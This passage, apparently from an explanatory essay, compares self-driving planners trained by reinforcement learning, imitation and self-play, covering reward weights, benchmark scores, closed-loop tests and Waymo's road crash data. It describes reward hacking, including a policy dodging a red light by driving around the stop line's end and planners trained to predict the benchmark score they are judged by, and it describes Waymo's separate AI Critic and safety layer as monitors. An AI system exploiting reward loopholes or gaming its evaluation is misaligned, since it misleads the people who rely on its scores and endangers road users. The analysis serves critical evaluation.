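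Even when a reward includes the right outcomes, its designers must decide how much each one counts. DriveZero's formula subtracts one point for a collision and adds half a point for reaching the goal. Taken literally, this means a car should accept a one-in-ten risk of a collision if it cannot reach its goal otherwise. No careful driver would take that risk. The teacher may never face such a choice in practice, but the point values still reflect their designers' judgement about risk, just as a recording reflects the driver's.

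I would not, however, treat the two assumptions as equivalent.

A reward function is short enough for engineers to read and correct. Extending the stop line across the oncoming lane, for example, would close the loophole in Tartu. But a flaw in a reward does more damage than a flaw in one driver, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns reward and applies it everywhere. Human drivers make a narrower range of mistakes, and few of them avoid a red light by driving around the end of the stop line.

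Waymo addresses this risk with additional checks. An AI system called the Critic looks for undesirable driving on the road and in simulation, so that the driving system isn't "grading its own homework". A separate safety layer in the car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. These checks help most when they catch errors that the reward misses. However, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the Critic, reinforcement learning and the safety checks all rely on the same internal description of objects and roads, so all three could miss an object absent from that description.

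### Training on the test's own criteria

A high PDMS is weaker evidence of good driving if the planner learned to predict PDMS. DriveSTA and DriveZero both did, and PaIR-Drive trained on scores from the NAVSIM simulator. These planners may drive well, but their scores partly reflect that training.

Lian and colleagues added a learned scorer to an ordinary cloned planner, without changing how it had learned its paths, and its PDMS rose from 88.1 to 90.2. In *DriveZero*, a smaller version of the student scored 93.9 when its target paths came from human drivers and 93.6 when they came from the teacher. The teacher's paths led to a higher score, 94.4, only when the extra destinations were included. All three versions chose between paths with a scorer trained on the components of PDMS. Replacing the human paths therefore raised the score by half a point at most, and the version that learned its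 paths from people came within a point of the human score.

Qualities that PDMS doesn't measure can also get worse. When PaIR-Drive refined the weaker of its two cloned planners, the score for agreement between successive plans fell from 87.7 to 74.2. DriveZero's teacher scored only 18.2 on the original scenes of a harder test set, compared with 79.1 for the cloned planner.

GIGAFLOW's results are less open to this doubt, because its designers wrote one reward and then tested the policy on three benchmarks with different rules. The reward still overlaps with the benchmarks' scores, since all of them penalise collisions, but the policy could not learn the peculiarities of each score.

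### Closed-loop and road tests

KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) explains that NAVSIM doesn't let a planner revise its plan. HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes as images, is a harder test because it runs in closed loop. Its main score combines the share of the route completed with the quality of the driving. Neither DriveSTA nor DriveZero was trained on it.

With their extra training scenes, DriveSTA scored 46.7 on HUGSIM and DriveZero 46.6. DrivoR-Scale, which learned from human paths and used the same source of extra scenes, scored 38.1, so the advantage extends to scenes the planners hadn't trained on. But on average DriveSTA completed only 56% of a route and DriveZero 55%, which is far too little for real roads. DriveSTA's second stage improved its driving on average but made it worse in the most extreme scenarios.

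DriveZero's student is also exposed to the compounding errors described earlier. The teacher learned to recover from its own mistakes, but the student only copies the teacher's paths from recorded frames and never drives during training. The extra simulated scenes seem to offset some of this weakness. On the harder NAVSIM test, they raised the student's score from 60.8 to 69.1 in the stage that starts the car away from its recorded position, but its score on the original scenes fell slightly.

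Xiaomi has put the teacher, but not the camera-only student, in a small fleet of real cars. It trained the teacher for these cards with self-play on its own logs. The cars' detection and mapping software supplied the positions that the simulator had provided. *DriveZero* describes a demonstration on a crowded urban road, which shows that the policy can drive in real traffic, but it gives no crash or intervention rates that would show whether the policy is safer than a person.

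The best road evidence comes from Waymo. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that over more than 170 million miles without a human driver, up to December 2025, Waymo's cars had between 82% and 92% fewer crashes in each of three categories than an average human driver would have over the same distance in the same cities. The categories are crashes that deployed an airbag, crashes that injured someone, and crashes that caused serious injury or worse. These figures are stronger evidence than any benchmark score because no reward designer can adjust the standard. We can't tell from them which training method is responsible, because Waymo's cars combine learning from data with reinforcement learning, laser scanners, detailed maps and the separate safety layer. The comparison is also with an average driver rather than a careful and competent one.
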